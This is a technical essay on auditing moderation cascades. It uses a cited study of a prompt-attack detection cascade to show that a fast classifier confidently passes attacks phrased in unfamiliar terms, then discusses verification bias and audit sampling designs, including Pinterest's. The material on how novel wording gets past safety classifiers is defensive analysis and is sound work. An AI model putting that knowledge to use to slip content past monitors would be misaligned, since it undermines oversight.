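| Familiar attacks | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.960 | 1.9% |
| Disguised attacks | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.927 | 3.8% |
| Unfamiliar attacks | 0.435 | 0.573 | 0.981 | 20.3% |

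In the first two regimes, Mamba added almost nothing to the cascade. On familiar attacks, the whole cascade did worse than LightGBM alone, which scored 0.968, so the pattern filter hurt performance more than Mamba helped it.

On unfamiliar attacks, the cascade without Mamba caught 889 (27.8%), missed 2,307 and raised 3 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.435. Escalating 20.3% of the prompts to Mamba caught 397 of the missed attacks and raised F1 to 0.573, but the cascade still caught only 40.2% of the attacks.

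Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 missed attacks as confident enough to bypass the escalation band. Their own counts contradict this, because Mamba recovered 397 of them, which it could do only if they fell inside the band. At most 1,910 attacks (59.8%) therefore passed without escalation. At least about 1,830 did, because Mamba missed only about 80 attacks when it judged the whole test set. If the platform's fast classifier confidently passed 60% of the new scams instead of 72%, the large model would not see 600 a day, and the escalated messages would still look normal with at most 400 scams added.

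The fast classifier fails this way because it depends on vocabulary. Words absent from its training data carry almost no weight, so an attack phrased in new terms receives a low score. Models that represent language better also missed unfamiliar attacks, but fewer of them. DeBERTa-v3 missed about half and Gemma-2-2B about a third. A probe on a chatbot's activations, like Anthropic's, doesn't count words, so the 60% figure can't be assumed to apply to it.

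#### How far to trust the second-stage score

Mamba's F1 of 0.981 is weak evidence that a cascade would do well if it escalated enough prompts, because 97% of the prompts in this test set are attacks and a model that flagged every prompt would score 0.985. Mamba cleared only 58 of the 100 harmless prompts. On a service where violations are rare, a model that flags 42% of harmless messages would be useless as a second check.

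Mamba may also have trained on the "unfamiliar" collections, which could have raised its score substantially. Majhi and colleagues used a single version of it in all three regimes and never state that its training left out the five held-out collections. In the same paper, Gemma-2-2B's score on the unfamiliar attacks rose from 0.795 in the main comparison to 0.997 after training on the mixture of all nine collections, and LightGBM's rose from 0.412 to 0.991. The mixture probably contained many of the prompts in the test set.

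The comparison between 0.573 and 0.981 may therefore be between a cascade whose fast classifier was not trained on these attacks and a model that was. The fast classifier's result is more reliable because its training excluded the five collections. It let through well over half of the attacks from those collections without a second check.

### Remedies that rely on what the fast classifier already knows

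#### Wider escalation bands

Widening the band does help. On the unfamiliar attacks, F1 rose from 0.478 to 0.573 when Majhi and colleagues widened the band from 0.05 to 0.15 on each side of the boundary. They also tested bands as wide as 0.35, but only on disguised attacks:

| Fast classifier | Band | Escalated | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.05 | 3.6% | 0.346 |
| LightGBM | 0.35 | 34.4% | 0.645 |
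| Support vector machine | 0.05 | 6.1% | 0.492 |
| Support vector machine | 0.35 | 54.6% | 0.825 |

The support vector machine is another simple classifier that works from word frequencies. The scores in this comparison are much lower than the 0.942 that the cascade reached on disguised attacks in the main results. Majhi and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the classifiers compared here may not have been trained on disguised text.

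Even the widest band leaves out every prompt that scores below 0.15. Escalating 54.6% of the platform's traffic would raise daily calls to the large model from 500,000 to about 5.5 million. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer attacks than the test set and might need less escalation, but the operator could not tell from the escalated messages whether the band was wide enough. Only a band that covers every score is certain to be wide enough, and the fast classifier would then save no calls to the large model.

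#### Better calibration

If a classifier's scores are calibrated, about 2% of the messages with a score of 0.02 really are violations. A classifier calibrated on familiar data can still make confident mistakes on new data. The support vector machines in the GuardChain study had calibrated scores on familiar data, but the calibration did not carry over to unfamiliar attacks, where they reached an F1 of only 0.379 to 0.424.

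Perfect calibration on current traffic wouldn't solve the problem either. On the platform, 1 in 10,000 cleared messages is a miss. A classifier that scored every cleared message 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated, and all 950 misses would be confident passes. Adding the 720 new scams would raise the miss rate to about 0.00018, a calibration error of less than one ten-thousandth. Calibration describes the average over all messages with the same score, so a small group of violations among millions of harmless messages barely changes it.

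#### Learned routers

A router is a small model that decides which items to escalate. Majhi and colleagues trained one on familiar attacks, giving it the fast classifier's score and five simple measurements of the text, such as length. They then set the router's threshold to favour accuracy, with a small penalty for each escalation.

The router worked well on familiar attacks, escalating 1.1% of prompts and reaching an F1 of 0.980, compared with 0.971 for a fixed band of 0.10. It escalated only 0.4% of prompts on disguised attacks, and F1 fell to 0.314. The fixed band reached 0.387 and the fast classifier alone reached 0.346, so the system did worse with the router than with no second stage. The router had learned from familiar data that confident scores were reliable.

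The router also scored 0.993 on the five collections that supplied the unfamiliar attacks, but in that test the fast classifier alone scored 0.991 because it had trained on all nine collections. The result therefore doesn't show that a router can find attacks that are missing from its fast classifier's training data. Majhi and colleagues suggest adding disguised prompts to the router's training data, or escalating more when a text contains many unknown words. Both would help with problems that someone has already thought of. A router needs examples of confident passes that turned out to be wrong to learn which ones to escalate, and an operator who checks only escalated items doesn't collect those examples.

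### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have long faced the same gap. A patient with a suspicious scan usually goes on to have a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis, while a patient with a normal scan usually goes home. If researchers judge the scan only by the patients who had a biopsy, their results will have verification bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positive results makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) look too low.

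Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that applies the disease rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Biopsies found disease in 50 of 75 patients with abnormal scans, which implies about 67 cases among all 100. They found it in 5 of 40 patients with normal scans, which implies 50 cases among all 400. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / (67 + 50), or 57%.

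Translated to a cascade, the correction becomes

sensitivity = upheld escalations / (upheld escalations + cleared messages × misses found / cleared messages audited)

If the operator audits no cleared messages, the last fraction is zero divided by zero, so the formula is undefined. Leaving the fraction out would give a sensitivity of 100% for any fast classifier, however bad. The share of escalations that the large model upholds is still unbiased. It is a predictive value, and *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values stay unbiased when the test result alone determines who gets checked. But this share doesn't measure how many violations the fast classifier cleared.

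User reports can't adequately replace the missing audits. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. An operator who checked escalated messages with the large model and relied on complaints for the rest would have the same problem, because many misses would never draw a complaint.

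Even specialists can easily overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found it in 54% of them.

A small audit makes the correction possible but imprecise. In the example by Cronin and Vickers, finding two diseased patients among the 40 with normal scans would give a sensitivity of 77%, and finding one would give 87%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. Finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

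The platform's daily audit has this weakness too. Suppose the large model's verdicts are correct and it upholds 5,000 escalations a day. Each miss in the audit sample represents 475 in the cleared traffic, so the expected two misses give an estimated sensitivity of 84%. Four misses would give 72%. The sample would contain no misses on about one day in seven, and the estimate would then be 100%.

### Learning from accepted items only

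A fast classifier that keeps learning from the large model's verdicts has a further problem, because its own decisions determine which verdicts it receives. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies this kind of learning in the abstract. A learner inspects apples one at a time and tastes or discards each one. It finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. In a cascade, escalating a message corresponds to tasting an apple, and clearing it to discarding one.

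Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate one of the main results. Take a learner that receives the right answer every time and makes at most *M*₊ false alarms and *M*₋ misses. There is a way to convert it into a randomised learner that receives answers only for the items it accepts. Over *T* items, the expected number of mistakes is then at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

A short calculation suggests where the second term comes from. Suppose the learner tastes a random share *p* of the apples it would otherwise discard. This causes up to *pT* unnecessary tastings. The learner discovers only a share *p* of its misses, so each of the *M*₋ lessons takes 1/*p* misses on average, for a total of *M*₋/*p*. The sum *pT* + *M*₋/*p* is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), where it equals 2√(*T* × *M*₋).

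With 10 million messages and a classifier that would need 10 misses to learn the rules if it saw the correct label for every message, the best share to check is 1 in 1,000. This results in about 10,000 unnecessary checks and 10,000 misses. The calculation gives both errors equal weight. In moderation, a missed violation is much worse than an unnecessary check, so the best share would be higher.

Some rules are especially hard to learn this way. If exactly one of infinitely many possible messages breaks the rules, and that message can recur, a learner with full feedback needs only one mistake to find it. Raman and colleagues show that with apple-tasting feedback, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to √*T*. If instead only one message is harmless and all others break the rules, one mistake is again enough, because the learner can accept everything and receive feedback each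 time. The platform's new scam resembles the hard case because it is a rare violation among messages that the classifier would normally clear.

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner chooses which item to judge next but still receives no feedback on the items it rejects.

A learner can also explore deterministically. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) constructs the first widely applicable learner for this setting that makes no random choices. But when no rule fits the data perfectly, it can make many more mistakes than a randomised learner. For the paper's hard classes of rules, if the best rule makes *k* mistakes on *T* items, a randomised learner makes roughly *k* + √*T* and a deterministic one roughly √(*kT*). With *k* = 100 and 10 million items, that is about 3,300 mistakes compared with 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. These guarantees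 also depend on choosing in advance a class of rules that contains a good one.

### Why retraining on escalated messages preserves the gap

Operators often improve a classifier through active learning, in which they label the items it is least certain about, usually those near the decision boundary, and retrain it on them. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the usual practice in image recognition, where a person checks a photo only if the model is uncertain. Attenberg and colleagues object that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look", because they avoid the cases in which a model is confident and wrong.

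Retraining on escalated messages has the same effect. The large model's verdicts correct the fast classifier's mistakes on messages that crossed the threshold but provide no labels for the rest. On the gaming forum, for example, most messages offering boosting receive scores around 0.04, but a few also mention prices, which pushes them over the threshold. The large model confirms that those few violate the new rule. A classifier retrained on them may learn that all boosting offers are forbidden, or only those that mention a price. Both rules fit the training data, so offers without prices may continue to pass.

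The damage is greater if the operator also uses cleared messages as examples of harmless content. In a month, the training data would gain up to 8,400 correctly labelled violations from the platform's new scam and 21,600 messages from the same scam labelled "harmless". If the confidently passed messages differ in wording from the escalated ones, the retrained classifier can fit both sets of labels and passes the mislabelled scams with even higher confidence. The error then carries over because this classifier selects the next month's escalations.

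Retraining can still narrow the gap by luck. If the 280 escalated scams closely resemble the other 720, a classifier trained on the 280 may start to recognise the rest. But the operator cannot confirm this from escalated messages, because they would include more of the new scam either if retraining worked or if the scammers sent more messages.

Reweighting the training data, a common correction for selective samples, can't make up for the missing labels either. It gives each labelled message a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, so a message with a 1 in 475 chance represents 475 messages. A confident pass outside any audit has no chance of selection, so no finite weight can make other messages represent it.

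### Searching for unknown unknowns

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes known unknowns, which are errors a model makes with low confidence, from unknown unknowns, which it makes with high confidence. The low score on a known unknown is a warning that the model may be wrong, but an unknown unknown has no such warning. In the paper's example, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats confidently labels a white dog a cat, because colour perfectly separated the two groups in its training data.

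Random checks find such errors slowly. Attenberg and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and a classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page, people must inspect about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier passed. Those 20,000 pages would also include about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged.

Attenberg and colleagues paid people to look for pages that would fool the classifier, with a larger reward the more confident it was in its mistake. Of the submissions, 27% exposed an error in the hate-speech classifier. Reviewers found errors in only 9% of a sample spread evenly over the range of scores. A quarter of the errors that participants exposed were pages the classifier had passed with complete confidence, while most errors in the sample were near misses. The submitted errors also formed coherent groups,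 which suggests that the classifier had failed to learn whole subjects. Because participants were searching for mistakes, the 27% figure doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary traffic.

Lakkaraju and colleagues automate the search with a method that sorts confidently classified items into groups with similar features and scores, checks one item from each group, and then checks more items from the groups where it has found errors. In an image experiment based on the dogs and cats, it outperformed both random selection and checking the least certain items. The method assumes that errors cluster together and that the available features can separate those clusters from everything else. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that no method can beat a blind search without these assumptions. They also let the method check 20% of the confidently classified items, which on the platform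 would mean 1.9 million messages a day.

### Giving every message a chance of audit

Targeted searches find more errors per check than random audits, but only an audit that gives every cleared message some chance of selection guarantees coverage without assuming where the errors are. If a rule excludes some messages entirely, the operator's data looks the same whether those messages are all harmless or all violations. If each message independently has at least probability *p* of reaching the large model, the probability that none of *n* messages reaches it is at most (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

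For the platform, *p* is about 1 in 475, so an average of 1.5 of the 720 confidently passed scams would enter the audit each day. The chance that no scam enters is 22% on a given day, but only about 1% over three days. Even when a scam is selected, the large model may fail to recognise it.

Messages can have different chances of being audited, as long as the operator knows each chance and none is zero. If the operator saved money by exempting messages that score below 0.01, or accounts with a long clean record, the few violations among them would stay as hidden as they were before the audit began, and anyone who discovered the exemption could exploit it.

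## How to choose which traffic to audit

The messaging platform's operator can spread its 20,000 daily audits evenly across cleared messages or concentrate them on those that scored just below the escalation threshold, as long as every cleared message has a known, nonzero chance of selection. This choice affects how many misses the audit finds and how precisely it estimates the miss rate, and improving one can worsen the other.

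### Weighting each miss by its chance of selection

Suppose a small forum clears 1,000 posts in a day. Of these, 100 scored close to the threshold and 900 far below it. The operator audits each of the 100 with probability 1/2 and each of the 900 with probability 1/30, for about 80 audits in total, and finds four misses near the threshold and one far below it.

Dividing 5 by 80 would give a miss rate of 6.3%. That is too high, because the sample contains far more than its share of risky posts. To correct for this, the operator counts each miss as one divided by its probability of selection:

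estimated misses = 4 × 2 + 1 × 30 = 38

The estimated miss rate is therefore 3.8%. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and in general it is

estimated misses = sum of 1/*π* over the misses found

where *π* is each miss's probability of selection. A miss with a *π* of 1/30 adds 30 to the estimate one time in 30 and nothing the rest of the time, so on average it adds exactly one. A miss with a *π* of zero never adds anything, so the estimate leaves it out. Meta, for example, estimates how often people view violating content on Facebook and Instagram from samples that cover more than 90% of views but exclude private conversations. Its figures therefore support no conclusion about violations in private messages.

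The operator should record each item's sampling probability when sampling, since later changes to the scores or the sampling rule can make the probability impossible to reconstruct. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes such a log at the payments company Stripe. Each row holds a payment's fraud score, the probability of letting it through, the decision the model would normally have made and the action the system took.

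If the operator selects each message independently, the variance of the estimate is

variance = sum of (1/*π* − 1) over all misses, found or not

Uniform sampling on the platform gives every message a *π* of 1/475. The variance is 950 × 474, or about 450,000, and the standard deviation is 671, so a daily estimate of the 950 misses is typically wrong by several hundred. Harmless messages don't appear in the formula, so auditors can skip most of them without losing precision. The estimate becomes imprecise when messages that turn out to be misses had a small probability of being sampled.

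### What an audit without misses can prove

Uniform sampling has the simplest arithmetic, especially when reviewers confirm no misses at all. If the miss rate is *r*, the chance that *n* uniform audits contain no miss is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives it for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm:

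upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, the operator needs 29,956 audits without finding a miss. The rule of three, a common shortcut, sets the upper limit on the miss rate at 3/*n* after *n* such audits, which gives 30,000. The platform does that many audits in a day and a half. If the large model catches only 90% of the misses it reads, the operator needs about 33,000.

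One confirmed miss raises the requirement to about 47,000 audits, and two raise it to about 63,000. A service's true miss rate must also be well below the limit for the service to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, which is half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that 30,000 audits will contain no misses. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. Meta publishes only an upper limit for some rare violations, because its samples contain too few of them for a precise estimate.

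Lawyers face a similar problem when they use software to search a large collection for relevant documents and want to know how many relevant ones remain unread. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the share of relevant documents in the unread set "elusion", a measure similar to the miss rate. A sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, and people in the field became somewhat fixated on that number. That margin is too wide for the platform, where two percentage points would be 200 times the miss rate.

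Document review also shows how an operator can misuse a clean sample. Under a rule called "accept on zero", the review ends if a random sample of unread documents contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, the team adds the sample to the training data, continues the review and tests again later. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) cites a detailed analysis of how this rule fails when a team repeats the test until it passes, since each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If a platform's miss rate is 1 in 10,000, an audit of 30,000 messages passes 5% of the time. An operator who keeps drawing fresh samples has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts, or three weeks. Daily monitoring also repeats tests, so it needs the sequential alarms that the next section covers.

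### How three sampling designs compare

Uniform sampling finds only two misses a day, so an operator will want to look where misses are more common. Suppose 500,000 of the platform's cleared messages score about 0.10, near the threshold, and contain 500 of the misses. The other 9 million are confident passes that score about 0.001 and contain the remaining 450. The table compares uniform sampling, sampling in proportion to the score, and stratified sampling, in which the operator divides the messages into groups and sets the number of audits for each.

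| Design | Audits near threshold | Audits of confident passes | Misses found per day | Standard deviation of estimated misses | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,053 | 18,947 | 2.0 | 671 | 20,000 |
| In proportion to score | 16,949 | 3,051 | 17.1 | 1,158 | 6,700 |
| Two strata, equal audits | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.5 | 655 | 21,000 |
| Two strata, best split | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4.8 | 561 | 28,600 |

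The last column gives each design's effective sample size, which is the number of uniform audits that would give an equally precise estimate. This follows the definition in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025).

Score-weighted sampling finds more than eight times as many misses as uniform sampling but measures the miss rate less precisely. It selects each confident pass with a probability of 1 in 2,950, so it finds one of the 450 misses among them about once a week. The estimate is about 3,450 on that day and around 500 on the other six, little more than half the true figure.

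The best design depends on what the operator wants from the audit. Seventeen misses a day provide far more examples for retraining than two, although nearly all resemble messages the system already escalates. Uniform sampling is about six times as effective as score-weighted sampling at finding misses that the fast classifier passes with confidence.

#### The square-root rule

Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that the variance is smallest when an item's selection probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error in the fast classifier's prediction. The classifier predicts "harmless" for every cleared message, so the expected squared error is the message's chance of being a miss. In the example, messages near the threshold are 20 times as likely to be misses as confident passes, so the lowest-variance design audits them √20, or about 4.5, times as often.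 Sampling in proportion to the score audits them 100 times as often.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to a pair of raters, one cheap and one expensive. Its best policy sends every item whose expected error exceeds a cutoff to the expensive rater. It sends each remaining item there with a probability that is proportional to the square root of the item's expected error and always above zero. A cascade with an audit has the same form, since it sends the large model all suspicious messages and a random few of the others.

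Angelopoulos and colleagues' estimator also uses the cheap ratings to reduce noise. This doesn't help in cleared traffic, because the fast classifier has given every message the same verdict. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the expected errors at the start. Here, an operator would need to know how likely each cleared message is to be a miss, which the audit is meant to help find out.

#### Evidence from rare-event data

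*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) compared similar designs on seven datasets, none from moderation. In one, a classifier had to find matching products in two shops' catalogues, where non-matching pairs outnumbered matches by 1,075 to one. The paper measured how accurately each design estimated the classifier's F1 score from a limited number of labels. Uniform sampling and stratified sampling with the same rate in every stratum had mean squared errors at least ten times those of the designs that favoured informative items. Dividing messages into strata therefore achieves little unless the operator also audits some strata at higher rates.

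Uniform sampling was competitive when the classes were more balanced, as in a set of tweets with about as many positive as negative examples. The large gains on rare matches may not carry over to an audit of cleared traffic, because F1 depends partly on the items a classifier flags, which a score-weighted sample covers well, while the miss rate depends only on the items it passes.

Marchant and Rubinstein's own method updates its selection probabilities as labels arrive. It had or tied for the lowest error on six of the seven datasets, but did no better than a fixed score-weighted design when the classifier's scores were already accurate. With only a handful of confirmed misses a day, the platform would have little data for updating the probabilities.

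### How Pinterest draws its daily sample

Pinterest has run score-weighted sampling every day for more than a year. The system that Dobi and colleagues describe estimates prevalence, the share of all views on the platform that go to violating content. Each day's population consists of every item that users saw at least once, and each item gets a weight

*w* = *C*^*ν* × (*s*^*γ* + *ε*)

Here *C* is the number of views that day, *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's enforcement models, and *ε* is a small positive constant that keeps every weight above zero. The exponents *ν* and *γ* control how strongly views and risk affect sampling. With both at 0, sampling is uniform. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item with twice the views, or twice the score, is about twice as likely to enter the sample. New items with no score yet receive a substitute, such as the day's median score.

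The population can contain tens of millions of items, so Pinterest uses weighted reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the data. For each item, the system draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and computes the key −log(*U*)/*w*, where *w* is the item's weight. It keeps the *m* items with the smallest keys, where *m* is the number of items the team can label that day. A larger weight makes the key smaller, so the item is more likely to be kept. The system also stores the largest key it kept, *τ*, to estimate each item's selection probability, which is approximately 1 − e^(−*wτ*).

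A language model that can process images then labels the sampled items. It receives the content and an expert-reviewed policy description, and returns a verdict, a short reason and a confidence level. Pinterest tunes the prompt mainly to avoid false positives.

The next step reweights the verdicts. With *Y* equal to 1 for a violating item and 0 otherwise, and *p* for the probability of picking an item on a single draw, the estimate is

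prevalence = sum of (*C* × *Y* / *p*) / sum of (*C* / *p*)

Both sums run over the sampled items. Under Pinterest's settings, *p* is proportional to *C* × (*s* + *ε*), so the views cancel and each item's weight is proportional to 1/(*s* + *ε*). A violating item with a score of 0.01 therefore moves the estimate about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.90.

Finally, the system computes a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. The standard error comes from the spread of *C* × (*Y* − prevalence) / *p* across the sample. As a check on unequal weights, the dashboard also shows a second kind of effective sample size, due to the statistician Leslie Kish:

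Kish's effective sample size = (sum of *a*)² / sum of *a*², where *a* = *C*/*p*

The effective sample size equals the number of items sampled when all the weights are equal, and falls close to 1 when a single item has nearly all the weight.

#### Results in production

| Policy area | Increase in the sample's share of violations | Labels per day | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0-fold | 50,000 | 6.0% |
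| B | 11.4-fold | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8-fold | 10,000 | 5.0% |

The increases are relative to a sample of the same size weighted by views alone. The minimum detectable change is the smallest difference between two separate seven-day averages, relative to the area's usual prevalence, that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect 80% of the time. Area C has the fewest labels and the smallest detectable change. More common violations or better risk scores could explain this, but Pinterest keeps both figures confidential.

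The calculation assumes that errors on different days are independent. Dobi and colleagues warn that this is often untrue, and check the results against past fluctuations. They attribute most short-term movement in many policy areas to inconsistent labelling and changes in the mix of topics, which a larger sample would not reduce.

They also simulated sampling that favours high scores more strongly, drawing samples of 10,000 from a population of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. Raising *γ* from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising *γ* to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At *γ* = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at *γ* = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

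### Applying the design to cleared traffic

Pinterest measures violations across the whole platform, but the same method can estimate a cascade's miss rate. The operator takes only the cleared messages as the population, sets *C* to 1 for each of them and uses the fast classifier's score as *s*. *Y* is 1 if reviewers confirm a miss, which removes the large model's false alarms. Since the operator already knows that there are 9.5 million cleared messages, the estimate simplifies to

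miss rate = sum of (*Y* / *π*) / 9,500,000

To measure how many people receive violating messages, the operator could set *C* to the number of recipients.

Pinterest's gains would probably be smaller in traffic that the fast classifier has already cleared. Pinterest's population includes items with high risk scores, where many violations are easy to find. A cascade has already escalated such items. The remaining violations are ones the fast classifier scored too low, so its score is less useful for finding them.

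The simulations in Dobi and colleagues' paper don't test this situation. They imitate an outdated score by making violating and harmless items harder to tell apart. The intervals widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe, while the estimates stayed unbiased. But even in the severe case, violating items had an average score of 0.5 and only about 0.3% of them scored below 0.05, whereas 450 of the platform's 950 misses score around 0.001. Kish's measure barely changed as precision fell, so Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations found.

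#### Setting a floor

A minimum selection probability prevents the worst outcomes. Pinterest's formula includes one through *ε*, but its value in the simulations is only one millionth. That keeps every item eligible but would raise the weight of a message with a score of 0.001 by only 0.1%. If the platform instead set *ε* to 0.0062, the average score of its cleared messages, half the total weight would come from the scores and half from *ε*. This would have the same effect as choosing half the audits by score-weighted sampling and half by uniform sampling.

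This mixture would find 9.6 misses a day, nearly five times as many as uniform sampling, with an effective sample size of about 22,800. The probability of auditing a confident pass rises from 1 in 2,950 to 1 in 818. For the 720 confidently passed scams from the previous section, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Scams audited per day | Days for a 95% chance of auditing at least one |
|---|---|---|
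| Uniform | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| In proportion to score | 0.24 | 12.3 |
| Half uniform, half by score | 0.88 | 3.4 |

The mixture also limits the loss of precision if the scores are useless. Because 10,000 audits are spread uniformly, every message has at least a 1 in 950 chance of selection. Even if every miss had a score of zero, the standard deviation would be only about 1.4 times that of a fully uniform audit.

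Drawing the two halves as separate samples lets the operator analyse the uniform half on its own, without weights, as a simple check on the more complicated estimate. The rule of three also applies directly to that half, though 30,000 audits then take three days.

Li and colleagues use a sample labelled for this purpose to set the proportions of the mixture. They estimate where the model's predictions go wrong, then choose the mixture with the lowest expected variance, allowing for errors in those estimates. They tested the method on survey data and on political, social and news texts that GPT-4o had labelled. When sampling relied on GPT-4o's stated confidence, its overconfidence led to tiny selection probabilities and often to wide intervals. The mixture was almost never worse than either uniform or confidence-based sampling, and it sometimes beat both by a large margin.

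Their preferred blend, which performed best in their tests, multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of averaging them. It doesn't guarantee a minimum probability, because a value close to zero can remain very small. With about ten misses a day, the platform would struggle to estimate the best proportions. A fixed uniform share is less efficient but doesn't depend on knowing where the fast classifier fails.

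Strata can also be based on something other than the score. Meta samples more heavily from parts of its services where violations are more likely, such as Groups if violations are more common there than in the Feed. A cascade's operator might do the same for a language that is rare in the fast classifier's training data. If 1% of cleared messages are in that language, a uniform audit includes 200 of them a day and takes 150 days to collect 30,000. Reserving a stratum of 2,000 a day for that language would cut this to 15 days.

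#### When one message dominates the estimate

Even with the floor, finding one miss among the confident passes adds 818 to the day's estimate of misses, close to the actual total of 950. A 2016 election poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times became known for a similar problem. According to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *How One Young Black Man Supporting Trump Massively Skews The LA Times* (2016), one 19-year-old respondent had as much as 30 times the average weight and could improve Donald Trump's national margin by a point. The Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) disputed that weighting was the main reason the poll differed from others.

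It is safer to keep large weights, average over a longer period and carefully check the messages that most affect the estimates than to cap the weights. A cap would make the platform's estimates steadier, but the largest weights belong to messages the fast classifier confidently passed, so it would systematically undercount the misses that are most important to measure. When an alert occurs at Pinterest, the system relabels the same sample and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to experts before anyone accepts the change as real.

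#### The smallest change the platform can detect

Pinterest's formula for the minimum detectable change shows how much harder the platform's task is. For a comparison of two separate weeks, it is

minimum detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(2/7) × (daily standard deviation / average)

With uniform sampling, the daily standard deviation is 671 and the average is 950, so the minimum detectable change from one week to the next is about 106%, which means the miss rate would have to roughly double. The half-uniform mixture lowers this minimum only to 99%, and the best split lowers it to 88%. Comparing two four-week periods instead of two weeks lowers the minimum for uniform sampling to 53%, but a problem could then persist for a month before it showed up in the average.

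The platform would have to audit millions of messages a day to reach Pinterest's 5% to 6.5% with uniform sampling. An operator with a smaller budget can still discover a new kind of violation by reading the misses it finds, long before the overall rate changes measurably.

### What the audit costs and when to run it

The platform's daily audit adds 4% to the large model's workload. Because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, halving the standard deviation would take four times as many audits, about 80,000 a day, or 16% of the existing workload.

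Pinterest's policy prompt takes about 3,000 tokens, each image 400, and the answer at most 100. With a prompt of that length, 20,000 audits a day would process 60 million tokens of policy text. The operator can cache this text because it is the same every time, and can run the audits in batches at a lower price. Pinterest does both, and Dobi and colleagues report that labels cost about 95% less than human review. Score-weighted designs may give reviewers more work, because messages near the threshold are harder to judge and likely to produce more false alarms.

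Pinterest runs its audit after users have seen the content and does not use the resulting labels to remove anything. The delay allows batch processing, and Pinterest needs the delay because the weights depend on the day's views.

Auditing messages before delivery would prevent very little harm. With uniform sampling, the platform would delay 20,000 messages to stop about two of its 950 missed violations, and the large model would wrongly block about 20 harmless messages. Senders might also notice the delay and work out which messages the system had checked. Delivery can wait for the audit where a single violation could be catastrophic, but escalating more messages would work better there than random sampling.

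An audit that runs after delivery needs a copy of each selected message, saved when the fast classifier scored it, because senders can edit or delete messages before the large model reads them. If scammers routinely deleted their messages within an hour and the audit ran at midnight, those messages would have almost no chance of being selected, regardless of the selection probability in the log.

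### Auditing blocked messages

Cleared traffic contains no wrongful removals, so measuring them requires a separate sample of removed traffic. Stripe faced this problem with payments that its fraud model blocked. Cardholders can't dispute a payment that never went through, so Stripe can't learn whether it was fraudulent. As a simple solution, Manapat describes letting a random 5% of these payments proceed and giving each one a weight of 20.

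In Manapat's invented example, a system processes a million payments and would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50. It lets 5,000 of those through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. The model's precision is therefore 80%, which implies 80,000 frauds among the 100,000 high-scoring payments. Another 10,000 frauds occur among payments with lower scores, so the model's recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

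To reduce losses, Stripe can let through a smaller share of payments as the score rises, perhaps only one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the top of the scale. This has the same drawback as score-weighted sampling of cleared traffic. The model's most confident mistakes are the least likely to be sampled, and a single legitimate payment let through at a rate of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments.

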